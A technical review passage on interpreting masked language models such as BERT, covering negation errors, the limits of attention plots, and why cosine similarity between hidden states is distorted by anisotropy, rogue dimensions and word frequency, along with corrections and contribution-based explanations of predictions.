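Training can make cosines reflect negation better. In *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations*, Truong, Verspoor and colleagues (2025) started from MPNet, a model that represents each sentence by one vector. It gave "Global warming is real" a cosine of 0.81 with "Global warming is a hoax" and only 0.78 with "There is no doubt that global warming is real". After further training on negated and hedged sentences, the cosines were 0.39 and 0.85. On a search test with pairs of contrasting queries, the model ranked 40.6% of pairs correctly, up from 8.1%, where random ranking would give 25%. These results are for sentence vectors, but the same risk applies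 to vectors for individual words. Without suitable training, a high cosine may mean little more than a shared topic.

### The attention check

Kalouli and colleagues also looked at attention to find out whether the pattern was specific to cosine similarity. They plotted the average attention in each layer for two sentences, "A mother is not a [MASK]" and "Joe comes from Athens or [MASK]". The first word received the most attention throughout, whatever its part of speech. *Not* and *or* received more attention only in the middle layers. Earlier research had associated these layers with grammar and the higher ones with meaning, so Kalouli and colleagues concluded that the models do not capture what the function words mean.

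The plots do not rule out that the models used *not* and *or*. Because of the residual connections, information from *not* that enters a hidden state in a middle layer can still be there at the end. Averaging also hides differences between the 12 heads of a layer: if one head gives *not* a weight of 0.9 and the others give it 0, the average is 0.075. Researchers disagree more broadly about whether attention weights explain predictions at all. Here, the first word gets the most attention regardless of what it is, which gives some reason to doubt that they do.

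### Later results on negation

The 2022 error rates come from three small models that were already a few years old. Later tests confirmed that the base version of BERT handles negation badly, but also found large differences between masked models.

In *The Self-Contained Negation Test Set*, Kletz, Amsili and Candito (2024) discuss a weakness of prompts based on facts. "A robin is not a [MASK]" has so many correct answers that none needs to be very probable, while the model strongly associates *robin* with *bird*. Their own prompts provide the relevant information, as in "Jessica is a dancer who likes to smoke. She is happy to [MASK]." They kept only prompts for which the model repeated the verb, here *smoke*, and then ruled that verb out by adding a negation to one of the two sentences. As a control, they added *very* before *happy*, which should change little.

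| Percentage of prompts where the model stopped repeating the verb | BERT base | BERT large | RoBERTa base | RoBERTa large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation in the first sentence | 1.2 | 16.5 | 66.9 | 82.8 |
| Negation in the second sentence | 3.6 | 44.7 | 27.7 | 64.7 |
| *very* in the second sentence | 25.5 | 42.9 | 23.3 | 26.0 |

BERT base responded more to *very* than to negation, and BERT large responded only slightly more to negation (44.7%) than to *very* (42.9%). Only RoBERTa large responded much more strongly to negation than to *very* in both positions, and it still repeated the forbidden verb in 17% and 35% of cases. The general claim that masked models ignore *not* is therefore too strong, although it fits BERT base quite well.

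Further training reduces the errors. Rezaei and Blanco (2025), in *Making Language Models Robust Against Negation*, trained models to recognize whether one sentence follows another, using false examples in which they had added or removed a negation. When they tested BERT base on Kassner and Schütze's negated prompts about Wikidata facts, the share for which it still predicted the original answer fell from 22.3% to 2.4%. But they warn that a model could reach an error rate of zero by answering at random. The same caution applies to ALBERT's low rate of forbidden words.

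CondaQA, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages that contain negation, is harder to pass by chance because it has definite right answers. Tan and Blanco (2026), in *Not all Negation Cues are Equal*, trained models to predict whether the next sentence contains a negation. The most useful training examples had negative prefixes or suffixes, as in *unable* or *careless*. Accuracy on CondaQA rose from 46.8% to 50.1% for BERT large and from 54.1% to 68.0% for RoBERTa large. However, Rezaei and Blanco had measured 64.9% for RoBERTa large without that training, so part of RoBERTa's gain may depend on how the researchers adapted the model to the test.

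Large language models also make mistakes with negation, but a negation can affect a model's prediction even when the answer is wrong. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, tested six open models on 648 pairs of prompts, one with a negation ("An animal that is not an amphibian is a") and one without. For each prompt they compared the logits of two candidate answers. The right answer had the higher logit more than 91% of the time without negation, but only 45% to 58% of the time with it, about as good as guessing. Even so, in over 95% of pairs, adding the negation shifted the difference between the logits in the right direction.

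Negation can change a model's scores considerably without changing which word it ranks higher. For example, *frog* might score 4 points above *mammal* without *not* and 1 point above it with *not*. When Zhou and colleagues blocked attention to most other tokens from a chosen late layer onwards, accuracy on negated prompts rose to between 64% and 69%. Later layers had been overriding a correct response to the negation. The overlap counts of Kalouli and colleagues could miss similar shifts in masked models, because two sentences can have the same first prediction with very different probabilities.

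The problem also affects commercial models. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, asked eight models questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" When a model had answered a question correctly without the negation, it gave the same answer to the negated question in 37% to 71% of cases. The rate was 52% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and about 40% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5. Models repeated an answer more often when they had been more confident in it. This agrees with one part of Kalouli and colleagues' proposal, that a strong association can outweigh a function word.

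Yoon and colleagues then traced the effect of negation through Google's Gemma 3 12B by replacing parts of its calculation with those from the question without *not*. The direct path from *not* to the position where the model produces its answer had little effect. Most of the influence went through other words, such as "the capital of". Gemma reads from left to right and is much larger than BERT, so the same route may not exist in BERT. But the result shows *not* can affect an answer mainly by changing how a model represents the words around it. Someone who compares the answer only with *not* could easily miss this.

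### Similar tokens in nested lists

Ballout, Krumnack and colleagues (2023), in *Opening the Black Box*, drew a more favourable conclusion from similarity maps. They argued that BERT can solve nested calculations step by step, much as a person would. Their task, ListOps, consists of operations on lists of digits, for example

[MAX 3 [MIN 0 5 3 4 5] [MIN 1 8 6 4 5] 5 9]

A person would first solve the inner lists, which gives [MAX 3 0 1 5 9], and then answer 9. Ballout and colleagues trained BERT base as a classifier that chose one of the ten digits as the answer, so it had no [MASK] to fill. It was right 61.6% of the time on sequences of 200 to 400 tokens. Accuracy rose to 95.1% on an easier version that replaced sums and medians with operations that pick the first or last item of a list.

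Ballout and colleagues compared every token in the input with every other token. They put the hidden states from one layer into a matrix H, with one row per token, and calculated

S = HHᵀ

Each cell of S is the dot product of two hidden states, so a token with a longer vector can appear more similar than one with a higher cosine. The effect may be small in BERT, where layer normalization limits how much the lengths vary, but the results are not strictly about cosine similarity.

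In the first layer, the digits were similar to one another, probably because BERT had already learned to represent numbers alike. In the last layer, the most similar tokens in the example above were the inner operators and the tokens that remain after the inner lists are solved. Ballout and colleagues concluded that the model had connected the tokens that determine the answer.

In this example, the answers to the inner lists, 0 and 1, are also the first digits in those lists, so a model that made tokens similar because they stand next to an operator could produce much the same map. A list such as [MIN 5 3 0 4 5], where the answer is in the middle, would distinguish the two explanations. Ballout and colleagues show two maps from the last layer and describe the pattern as common, but do not report how often it occurred. BERT classifiers usually make their prediction from the classification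 token, and similarity among the digits does not show which digits affected that token.

Ballout and colleagues checked this conclusion further by training BERT on short sequences and testing it on longer ones. On the easier version of the task, accuracy was 99.9% for 20 to 50 tokens, 76.1% for 50 to 200 and 52.5% for 200 to 400. They consider this evidence of a general strategy, because guessing would give 10%. However, a model that reliably solved the inner lists first should lose less accuracy on longer sequences. A shortcut could also beat 10%. The largest digit in a long list is often 9 and the smallest is often 0, so a model could often get the answer from the first operator alone.

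A prediction based on attention maps was more successful. The maps looked clearer in layer 10 than in layer 12, so Ballout and colleagues tried training mainly one of these layers while leaving most of the model unchanged. On the easier version, training layer 10 gave 86.1% accuracy and training layer 12 gave 80.8%. In a third task, BERT identified the winner of every test game of tic-tac-toe, but the attention maps highlighted the winning line only when it was horizontal, not when it was vertical or diagonal.

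## What a cosine between two hidden states measures

A dark cell under *insects* does not by itself show that the predicted word has a related meaning. In layer 11 of BERT, pairs of tokens picked at random from Wikipedia have an average cosine of about 0.5, and almost 90% of that average comes from one of the 768 coordinates. How common a word is also affects its cosines, and the scale that training happens to give each coordinate can affect them too. Several simple corrections bring the cosine closer to human judgements of meaning, but Kalouli and colleagues do not mention using any of them.

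### Anisotropy and the need for a baseline

If the hidden states in a layer pointed in all directions equally often, random pairs would have an average cosine of 0. Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, tested this with the base version of BERT, GPT-2 (a model that reads from left to right) and an older model called ELMo. The average was above 0 in every layer after the input. This property, anisotropy, is measured as

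A = average of cos(h(x), h(y)) over random pairs of tokens x and y

where h(x) is the hidden state of x at the layer in question. Geometrically, the vectors lie in a narrow cone. In GPT-2's last layer the average is close to 1, so almost any two words there look nearly identical.

BERT's anisotropy tends to increase from layer to layer, but it drops sharply between layers 11 and 12. *All Bark and No Bite* (Timkey and van Schijndel, 2021) reports average cosines of 0.506 in layer 11 and 0.370 in layer 12, based on 500,000 random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia. Kalouli and colleagues chose layer 11, where unrelated tokens have the highest average cosine.

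A cosine therefore means little without a baseline from the same layer of the same model. Ethayarajh gives the example of a word whose hidden states in different sentences have an average cosine of 0.95. If random pairs average 0, the word's vector hardly depends on its context. If random pairs average 0.99, the word's vectors are less alike than those of unrelated words. Ethayarajh's solution is to subtract the baseline:

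adjusted cosine = cos(a, b) − A

This could explain why RoBERTa's matrices look darker than BERT's. Timkey and van Schijndel measured an average cosine of 0.696 for layer 11 of RoBERTa. A cosine of 0.70 would be 0.19 above the average in BERT but almost equal to the average in RoBERTa. The darker colours therefore do not show that RoBERTa connects its predictions more closely with the context. The same explanation may apply to ALBERT, but neither study tested that model.

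Random pairs from different texts are also a lenient baseline for a matrix. Ethayarajh found that words in the same sentence are more alike than random words in every layer of BERT. If the matrix compares words in a completed sentence, the cosine between *wings* and *insects* could exceed the baseline just because they share a sentence. A stricter test would put an unrelated word in the blank, as in "All insects have Tuesday", and check how much lower its cosine with *insects* is than that of *wings*.

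Subtracting the same number from every cell makes the matrix paler but doesn't change which cell is darkest. If all coordinates contributed about equally to the cosines, the ranking of the cells could still be informative.

### One coordinate out of 768

The coordinates do not contribute equally. Timkey and van Schijndel wrote the cosine as a sum with one term for each coordinate:

cos(u, v) = Σᵢ uᵢvᵢ / (|u| |v|)

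Averaging each coordinate's term in the cosine over random pairs of hidden states shows how much that coordinate adds to the average cosine. In layer 11 of BERT, one of the 768 coordinates supplied 0.447 of the average cosine of 0.506, or 88.4%. In the same layer of XLNet, another transformer, one coordinate supplied 99.6%. The largest share was 3% in word2vec and 11% in GloVe, two older methods that give each word one fixed vector.

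Timkey and van Schijndel call such coordinates rogue dimensions. Their values lie far from zero and vary a lot between tokens. In the last layer of XLNet, one coordinate has an average value of 180, while the others average about −0.08.

The cosine can still be useful when one coordinate contributes a large part of the average cosine. If that coordinate had nearly the same large value for every token, it would raise all the cosines, and the differences between them would still come from the other coordinates. A coordinate whose average value is zero could vary so much that it determined which pairs look similar. To find out which coordinates produce the differences, Timkey and van Schijndel removed the largest contributor, recomputed the cosines for the same pairs, and correlated them with the originals. The square of this correlation is the share of the variance in the original cosines that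 the new ones explain.

| Layer of BERT | Average cosine of random pairs | Share from the largest coordinate | Variance explained without that coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (before the first layer) | 0.066 | 15.9% | 99.9% |
| 2 | 0.224 | 79.0% | 58.0% |
| 6 | 0.382 | 79.2% | 34.3% |
| 10 | 0.396 | 81.7% | 11.9% |
| 11 | 0.506 | 88.4% | 4.6% |
| 12 | 0.370 | 68.6% | 21.3% |

Layer 11 has the most extreme value in all three columns. Cosines computed without one coordinate explain only 4.6% of the variance of the original cosines, so largely different pairs look similar. RoBERTa depends less on a single coordinate. In its layer 11, the cosines explain 59.1% of the variance without the coordinate that contributes most, and 31.9% without the top three.

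An example with three coordinates shows how this can happen. Let a = (10, 1, 0), b = (10, 0, 1) and c = (2, 1, 0). Then

cos(a, b) = 100 / (√101 × √101) = 0.990

cos(a, c) = (20 + 1) / (√101 × √5) = 0.934

The cosine between a and b is 0.990, and the cosine between a and c is 0.934. The first coordinate supplies all of the former and most of the latter. Without it, a and c are both (1, 0) and b is (0, 1), so a is identical to c and at right angles to b. If a stood for *wings*, b for *all* and c for *insects*, the matrix would show a darker cell for *wings* and *all* than for *wings* and *insects*, even though *wings* and *all* have only one large coordinate in common.

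Rogue dimensions also affect conclusions about how context changes word representations. Ethayarajh found that words in the same sentence become less alike in BERT's upper layers, except at layer 12. When Timkey and van Schijndel removed the five dimensions that contributed most to the cosine, words in the same sentence became steadily more alike from layer to layer. The average cosine of random pairs fell to 0.25 or less in every layer of every model. Kalouli and colleagues cite Ethayarajh to support their view that function words become similar to the rest of the sentence in higher layers. For BERT, the cosines without those five dimensions support that view better than the original ones.

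### Do the same figures apply to the matrix?

The interface computes its matrix from layer 11, so its colours may mostly reflect one coordinate. This is an inference, since nobody appears to have repeated the test on the interface's sentences. Kalouli and colleagues used the uncased version of BERT base, which lowercases its input, but Timkey and van Schijndel do not specify which version of BERT they used.

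However, there is direct evidence of extreme coordinates in the uncased version. In *BERT Busters*, Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021) searched the layer normalization at the end of each layer for coordinates with unusually large scales and offsets. They found two, at positions 308 and 381 (counting from 0). Up to 95% of the tokens they examined had abnormally large values at these positions, and removing both coordinates made the vectors fairly evenly spread.

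The position of the extreme values depends on the copy of the model. Kovaleva and colleagues noticed that the copies of BERT base distributed by Google and Hugging Face differ in the position and sign of these values. *Positional Artefacts Propagate Through Masked Language Model Embeddings* (2020) reports yet another position, the 557th coordinate, which had the lowest value in 96.6% of 3.68 million token vectors from BERT base. Anyone who wants to remove a rogue dimension must first locate it in their copy.

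The choice of token pairs could matter even more. Timkey and van Schijndel compared random tokens from passages of 128 tokens, while each row of a matrix compares a few words in one short sentence. They also found that rogue dimensions often have distinctive values for full stops and for the first token in the input. In layers 2 to 11 of RoBERTa, pairs of first-position tokens had an average cosine above 0.99, compared with 0.564 for tokens in other positions.

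Some of the variance in the test may therefore come from pairs that include a full stop or a first token. In BERT, the first token is the classification token, which the published matrices leave out. Among ordinary words such as *all*, *insects* and *wings*, the rogue dimension might be fairly constant, and the other dimensions might explain more than 4.6% of the differences. If it varies among them, a cell could be dark because of a word's position in the sentence. Redrawing the matrix without the rogue dimension would show which is the case for a given sentence.

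### Large coordinates and the model's predictions

Timkey and van Schijndel found that rogue dimensions dominate the cosine more than they dominate the model's predictions, so a cosine dominated by them may be a poor guide to the model's behaviour. They set one coordinate at a time to zero in a single layer and measured how much the model's probabilities changed over 10,000 predictions. In the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, removing the rogue dimensions changed the predictions very little. The mismatch was smaller in BERT, where removing a rogue dimension often had a larger effect than removing an ordinary one.

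Kovaleva and colleagues found much larger effects when they removed the extreme coordinates from all layers at once. Removing the two coordinates from uncased BERT-base raised its average penalty on hidden words from 2.30 to 4.53, which is like lowering the probability of the correct word from about 10% to about 1%. Removing two random coordinates raised the penalty only to 2.31. Without its extreme coordinates, RoBERTa's penalty rose from 1.99 to 7.85, and the model filled some blanks with words that made no sense.

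The two results are compatible because changing one layer near the end leaves most of the calculation intact, while changing every layer disrupts it from the start. The model's predictions can also depend on a coordinate that doesn't distinguish one word from another. If the coordinate's value is large for almost every token, later layers may rely on it as a constant, and removing it would disrupt their calculations for all words.

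BERT can also learn to work without these coordinates. Kovaleva and colleagues trained it to rate how similar two sentences are. Removing both coordinates after this training lowered its score by 44.1 points, but removing them beforehand lowered it by only 1.6. Leaving a coordinate out of the cosine, however, changes only how the vectors are compared, not the model itself.

### Frequent words

Cosines also tend to be too low for common words. In *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity*, Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2022) compared cased BERT base with human judgements on about 5,400 pairs of sentences. The sentences in each pair share a noun or verb, used with the same meaning in some pairs ("avoid the company of gamblers" and "avoided the ball") and with different meanings in others ("carry your camping gear" and "sound carries well over water"). They averaged each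 word's hidden states over the last four layers and counted two uses as having the same meaning if their cosine was above 0.8, the threshold that worked best on the training examples.

For the most frequent tenth of the examples, people judged that 54% of pairs had the same meaning, while the cosine method found only 25%. Zhou and colleagues still found lower cosines for common words after controlling for part of speech, whether the word had the same form in both sentences, and the number of meanings. They needed the last control because common words often have more meanings, which could explain the lower cosines. They also found the effect in a second dataset that includes pairs of different words, even among pairs that people had rated as equally similar.

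Zhou and colleagues suggest a geometric explanation. They took ten hidden states for each of 39,621 words and calculated the radius of the smallest ball that contained all ten. More frequent words had larger balls, with a correlation of 0.62 between the radius and the logarithm of the frequency. In two dimensions, a ball with radius r and its centre at distance d from the origin covers an angle of

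2 arcsin(r / d)

as seen from the origin. For d = 10, this is 23° if r = 2 and 60° if r = 5. Suppose that another word's vector points along the edge of the ball, and that people consider two uses similar if their vectors are within 10° of each other. If the hidden states are evenly spread over the angle, 43% of them count as similar for the small ball but only 17% for the large one. The argument assumes that the ball still touches the other word's vector as it grows, and it does not explain why common words have lower cosines with themselves.

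Function words are among the most common words in English, so this effect could make the cells under *all* and *no* paler than those under *insects*. But the first dataset contains only nouns and verbs, so its results may not apply to quantifiers. Frequency also seems unlikely to explain why the cell under *all* is coloured for *nothing* but white for body parts, because *nothing* is a common word too. The effect is more of a problem for comparisons between columns, such as concluding from a pale column that *all* had no effect on the model's prediction.

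Correcting for frequency is not simple. Adding frequency to a statistical model that predicted human ratings from cosines raised the explained variance only from 44.3% to 44.6%.

### Same predictions, different cosines

Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, proved that two models can make identical predictions but have different cosines. They studied linear recommendation models, which learn a vector for each user and each item, such as a film. A user's predicted score for an item is the dot product of their vectors. If the rows of P are the user vectors and the rows of B are the item vectors, the matrix of all scores is PBᵀ.

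Now multiply each coordinate of the user vectors by some nonzero number and divide the same coordinate of the item vectors by that number. If D is the diagonal matrix of these numbers, the scores stay the same:

(PD)(BD⁻¹)ᵀ = PDD⁻¹Bᵀ = PBᵀ

But the dot product of two item vectors changes from bᵢbⱼᵀ to bᵢD⁻²bⱼᵀ, and their lengths also change, so their cosine is usually different. For example, a user with the vector (4, 2) has scores of 6 and 2 for items with the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1), whose cosine is 0. Halving the user's first coordinate and doubling the items' first coordinates gives (2, 2) for the user and (2, 1) and (2, −1) for the items. The scores are still 6 and 2, but the cosine between the items is now 0.6.

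Whether training leaves the scale of each coordinate free depends on how it penalizes large numbers. If the penalty applies only to the product of the learned matrices, all rescaled versions of the model are equally good, and the cosines are arbitrary. In one extreme case, every item has a cosine of 0 with every other item. If the penalty applies to the user and item vectors separately, it fixes the scale and the cosines are unique, although Steck and colleagues note that they may not be the best measure of similarity. In a simulation with 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five groups, the cosines between items differed greatly depending on the scaling.

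Steck and colleagues expect deep networks to have similar or worse problems, but their proof does not cover them. BERT's hidden states cannot be rescaled as freely, because doing so would usually affect the predictions. If someone doubled one coordinate of a layer's output, they could halve the matching weights in the next layer's query, key and value matrices to compensate. But the residual connection also adds the doubled coordinate directly to the attention output, and layer normalization then uses all the coordinates to calculate their mean and standard deviation.

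The argument applies more directly to the prediction head, which calculates z · e(w), a dot product much like the one between user and item. If one coordinate of z is doubled, by doubling its scale and offset in the layer normalization, and that coordinate is halved in every output vector, all the logits stay the same. In a model with separate tables for input embeddings and output vectors, this would change the cosines between output vectors without changing any prediction. BERT uses one table for both, so halving the coordinate would also change the model's input. Even so, a coordinate's scale can suit the model's calculations without being a good weight for comparing meanings.

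### Correcting the cosine

Timkey and van Schijndel tested four corrections on 4,577 pairs of words that people had rated for similarity. They averaged each word's hidden states over 200 to 500 sentences, ranked the pairs by the similarity of these averages, and measured how well this ranking matched the human one. In the table, x is a vector, and μ and σ contain the mean and standard deviation of each coordinate over a large sample of text.

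| Correction | Calculation | Effect on agreement with human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Subtracting the mean | x − μ | Large gains in most models, but not in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet |
| Standardizing | (x − μ) / σ, separately for each coordinate | The best results overall, with gains everywhere except in BERT's early layers |
| Removing top components | Subtract μ, then remove the seven directions with the most variance | Gains in most cases, but poor results in the last layers of RoBERTa and GPT-2 |
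| Rank correlation | Replace each number by its rank within the vector, then correlate the ranks | Gains in all layers of all models, though often smaller than from the two previous methods |

Without a correction, the cosine's agreement with human ratings dropped in the later layers. After correction, the later layers did about as well as the middle ones or better. The drop had led researchers to believe that the later layers lose information about word meaning, but the rogue dimensions had only obscured that information in the cosine.

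Standardizing also works on the three vectors from the earlier example. Suppose that in a large sample the first coordinate has a mean of 8 and a standard deviation of 4, and the other two each have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The vectors become a = (0.5, 1, −1), b = (0.5, −1, 1) and c = (−1.5, 1, −1). The cosine between a and b is −0.78, and the cosine between a and c is 0.40, so a is closer to c than to b. If we only subtracted the mean, the first coordinate would still have much larger values than the others, which is why subtracting the mean fails when a rogue dimension also has a very high variance.

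For a similarity matrix, the means and standard deviations should come from a large amount of text processed by the same layer, because a sentence with three context words is far too small a sample. Many of the corrected cosines will be negative, so the colour scale needs to distinguish them from zero. The benefit of the correction is less certain for a matrix than for the word pairs in the test, because the test averaged hidden states over hundreds of sentences, which removes most of the effect of context, while a matrix uses hidden states from a single sentence.

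Rank correlation needs no sample, and an extreme coordinate counts only as the highest or lowest rank. *Beyond Cosine Similarity* (Ai, 2026) proposes recos, a different measure based on order. Recos divides the dot product by the largest value it could reach if the coordinates of both vectors were sorted in the same order (or in opposite orders, if the dot product is negative). It agreed better with human ratings than the cosine in 71 of 77 combinations of model and dataset, but the average gain was only 0.29 points on a 100-point scale. For BERT, the score rose from 75.52 to 75.65. In the example with three vectors, recos is 1 for a and c and 0.990 for a and b. It ranks the two pairs correctly, but the difference would be invisible in coloured cells.

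Another approach is to train the model so that its cosines reflect similarity. Steck and colleagues recommend this for models that would otherwise learn from dot products.

### When the cosine is reliable

Some models need no correction. Parupudi (2026), in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, compared 19 similarity measures on 19 models and seven datasets of sentence pairs. The results depended on how much of the variance lay in the coordinate that varied most. In ten models this share was below 1%, and no other measure did noticeably better than the cosine. In the other nine, rank correlation improved agreement with the correct answers by 0.053 on average. This gain is substantial because the cosine's agreement, measured as a correlation, was only 0.324.

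To check the cause, Parupudi removed the ten directions with the most variance. In the nine models with a dominant coordinate, the cosine's score rose from 0.324 to 0.417, and the advantage of the best alternative measures shrank by 87%. Removing ten random directions shrank that advantage by only 10%. In the other ten models, removing the top directions lowered the cosine's score slightly, by 0.014, because these directions contained useful information, so removing them by default can do harm.

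BERT base was barely in the group with a dominant coordinate. Its share was 1.5%, compared with 8.4% for RoBERTa and 41% for GPT-2. But these figures are for sentence vectors, which for these three models are averages over all tokens. They do not measure how much a single coordinate affects the cosine between two words in layer 11, where Timkey and van Schijndel found a much larger influence.

Researchers have also questioned whether anisotropy is inevitable. Machina and Mercer (2024) found in *Anisotropy is Not Inherent to Transformers* that the large Pythia models, which read from left to right, have evenly spread vectors. This may not hold for the whole family, since Parupudi measured an average cosine of 0.58 between random sentences in the smaller Pythia-410M. In *On Isotropy Calibration of Transformer Models*, Ding, Martinkus and colleagues point to evidence that vectors can be evenly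 spread within small regions even if they form a narrow cone overall. On this view, anisotropy need not limit what a model can represent.

A high average cosine does not always make comparisons unreliable. In Parupudi's tests, random sentences had an average cosine of 0.70 in E5-large, a model trained to compare texts, but its most variable coordinate held only 0.2% of the variance. E5-large was one of the ten models for which the cosine worked as well as any alternative. A matrix from such a model would look dark everywhere on a scale from 0 to 1, but the differences between its cells could still be meaningful. BERT's layer 11 has a lower average cosine, 0.51, but a single coordinate can determine which cells are darkest.

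## From similarity to a reason for the prediction

Even if cosine measured similarity of meaning perfectly, a dark cell under *insects* would not explain why a model predicted *wings*. We would still have to infer that *insects* is a reason for the prediction because it is similar to *wings*. This inference works for an older, simpler kind of model that scores each candidate by its similarity to the context. BERT does much more to the vectors before it scores a candidate, so the inference rests on assumptions that can fail.

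### A model that predicts by similarity

The continuous bag-of-words model (CBOW), one of the two designs behind word2vec, also predicts a missing word from the words around it. Each word has an input vector v for its role in the context and an output vector u for its role as a candidate. As Rong (2014) sets out in *word2vec Parameter Learning Explained*, the model averages the input vectors of the C context words and takes the dot product of this average with each output vector:

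h = (1/C) Σⱼ v(cⱼ)

logit(w) = u(w) · h = Σⱼ u(w) · v(cⱼ) / C

Softmax then turns the logits into probabilities, as in BERT. In the last expression, the logit is exactly the sum of one term for each context word.

Suppose the context is *bird can* and the only candidates are *fly* and *swim*. Let the output vectors be (2, 0) for *fly* and (0, 2) for *swim*, and the input vectors (1, 0.2) for *bird* and (0.1, 0.1) for *can*. The contribution of *bird* to *fly* is (2 × 1 + 0 × 0.2) / 2 = 1.0. The other contributions follow in the same way:

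| Candidate | From *bird* | From *can* | Logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fly | 1.0 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.69 |
| swim | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.31 |

This is a similarity matrix with dot products in place of cosines, and it explains the prediction. *Bird* gave *fly* most of its score. *Can* added 0.1 to both candidates, so it played no part in the choice between them. If someone set the vector of *bird* to zero, the logit of *fly* would fall by exactly 1.0. (Deleting a word is a different change, because the average then covers fewer words. Without *can*, the logit of *fly* would rise to 2.0, even though *can* had contributed a positive amount.)

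Cosines fail to explain the prediction even in this example, because they ignore vector length and the input vector of *can* is very short. *Fly* has a cosine of 0.98 with *bird* and 0.71 with *can*, so *can* looks almost three quarters as important as *bird*, although it contributed only a tenth as much to the logit of *fly*. *Swim* has a cosine of 0.20 with *bird* and 0.71 with *can*, but *bird* contributed twice as much to its logit.

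Dot products work as explanations in CBOW because training adjusts the same quantity that the model later uses to make predictions. After each example, the output vectors change by

u(w) ← u(w) − η (p(w) − t(w)) h

where η is a small step size and t(w) is 1 for the correct word and 0 for all others. The output vector of the correct word moves towards the context average, and the output vectors of the other words move away from it. If *fly* often occurs near *bird* in the training text, their dot product grows, and *bird* then raises the score of *fly*. The model never takes the dot product of two input vectors, such as those of *bird* and *can*.

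### Adding one attention head

CBOW gives all context words equal weight, but attention does not. In *Bidirectional Attention as a Mixture of Continuous Word Experts*, Wibisono and Wang (2023) proved that training a masked language model with one layer and one attention head is equivalent to training a CBOW model with variable weights. Each position in the sentence makes its own prediction, and the attention weights determine how much it counts. In simplified notation, the logit of candidate w for a blank at position m is

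logit(w) = Σⱼ αⱼ u(w) · (eⱼ + pⱼ) + g(w) + d(w, m)

Here αⱼ is the attention weight of the blank on position j, eⱼ is the input embedding of the token at that position, and pⱼ is the vector for the position itself. The last two terms do not depend on the context words, since g(w) is a constant for the candidate and d(w, m) depends on the blank's position in the sentence. Only the product u(w) · eⱼ corresponds to the similarity in CBOW.

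The attention weight depends on the token at position j, on both positions and, through the softmax, on the other tokens in the sentence. It does not depend on the missing word, so the weights are the same for the candidates *fly* and *swim*. If the head puts a weight of 0.05 on *bird* and 0.95 on *can*, and we ignore the position vectors and constants, *bird* contributes 0.05 × 2 = 0.10 to the logit of *fly* and *can* contributes 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.19. *Can* now contributes almost twice as much as *bird*, although the dot products and cosines between the words have not changed.

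The vector u(w) also differs from the output vector in the prediction head's table, because u(w) includes the effect of the value matrix and the matrices after it. If the value matrix swapped the two coordinates, *bird* would enter the prediction as (0.2, 1) and support *swim* instead of *fly*. But a matrix of cosines between the original vectors would still show *bird* as close to *fly*.

Wibisono and Wang could write the logit as a weighted sum because they simplified the model. Their model omits layer normalization and uses linear layers where BERT has a nonlinear feed-forward network.

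### From one head to a full transformer

Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions*, worked out what a word's contribution involves in a full transformer. They studied models that read from left to right, such as GPT-2. Because of the residual connections, a token's final state is the sum of its initial vector and everything that the layers added to it. Leaving aside biases and the final normalization, the logit is then also a sum:

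logit(w) = x₀ · u(w) + Σₗ fₗ · u(w) + Σₗ Σⱼ aₗⱼ · u(w)

In this formula, x₀ is the initial vector, fₗ is what the feed-forward network in layer l adds, and aₗⱼ is what attention in layer l adds from position j. Calculating aₗⱼ requires the state at position j, the scaling by layer normalization, and each head's value matrix, attention weight and output matrix. A cosine between two hidden states does not apply this scaling, the attention weights or the matrices.

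Even aₗⱼ is the contribution of a position rather than a word, because states in the later layers mix information from several words. Ferrando and colleagues illustrate this with a model that predicts *time* after a phrase containing *upon*. Two positions add 10 and 4 to the logit. *Upon* makes up half of the state at the first position and a quarter of the state at the second, so its share is

10 × 1/2 + 4 × 1/4 = 6

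This tracking assumes that each state is a weighted average of the states in the layer below. The feed-forward networks are nonlinear, so their outputs cannot be divided among the words as simply. The word contributions therefore leave out the feed-forward terms and do not add up to the whole logit. BERT's prediction head is also difficult to split because it applies the nonlinear GELU function before scoring the candidates.

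To test the method, Ferrando and colleagues used pairs of sentences in which a known word determines the correct grammar. In one example, GPT-2 had to choose between *has* and *have*, and the method correctly identified the subject, *report*, as the main influence. The method agreed with the grammatical evidence more consistently than methods based on gradients or on erasing words. This is encouraging but indirect evidence of faithfulness, because a model can choose the right verb form without relying on the grammatical rule.

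### Similarity and co-occurrence

BERT does use one similarity directly: its prediction head takes the dot product of the processed [MASK] state with each candidate's output vector. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *On the Sentence Embeddings from Pre-trained Language Models*, explain what this dot product represents in a well-trained model. If h(c) is the state for a context c, and w(x) is the output vector of a word x, then

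h(c) · w(x) ≈ log p(x | c) + λ(c) = PMI(x, c) + log p(x) + λ(c)

The term λ(c) is the same for all candidates, so it does not affect which one wins. The term log p(x) reflects how common the word is. PMI, or pointwise mutual information, measures how much more often the word and the context occur together than they would by chance:

PMI(x, c) = log [ p(x, c) / (p(x) p(c)) ]

Suppose that *wings* makes up 0.1% of all words but fills 10% of blanks in contexts like "All insects have [MASK]". The PMI is log 100 = 4.6, and log p(x) is −6.9. They add up to −2.3, the logarithm of 10%, so this dot product is clearly linked to the prediction. But c is the whole masked sentence, and the formula does not divide the PMI among *all*, *insects* and *have*.

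Replacing the dot product with a cosine would weaken the link, since output vectors differ in length. Li and colleagues measured an average length of 0.95 for the 100 most frequent words in BERT's table and 1.45 for the rarest group they examined. If the [MASK] state had a length of 20 and a cosine of 0.3 with two candidates of these lengths, its dot products with them would be 5.7 and 8.7. Before biases are added, that difference of 3 would make the second candidate about 20 times as probable as the first, although their cosines are equal.

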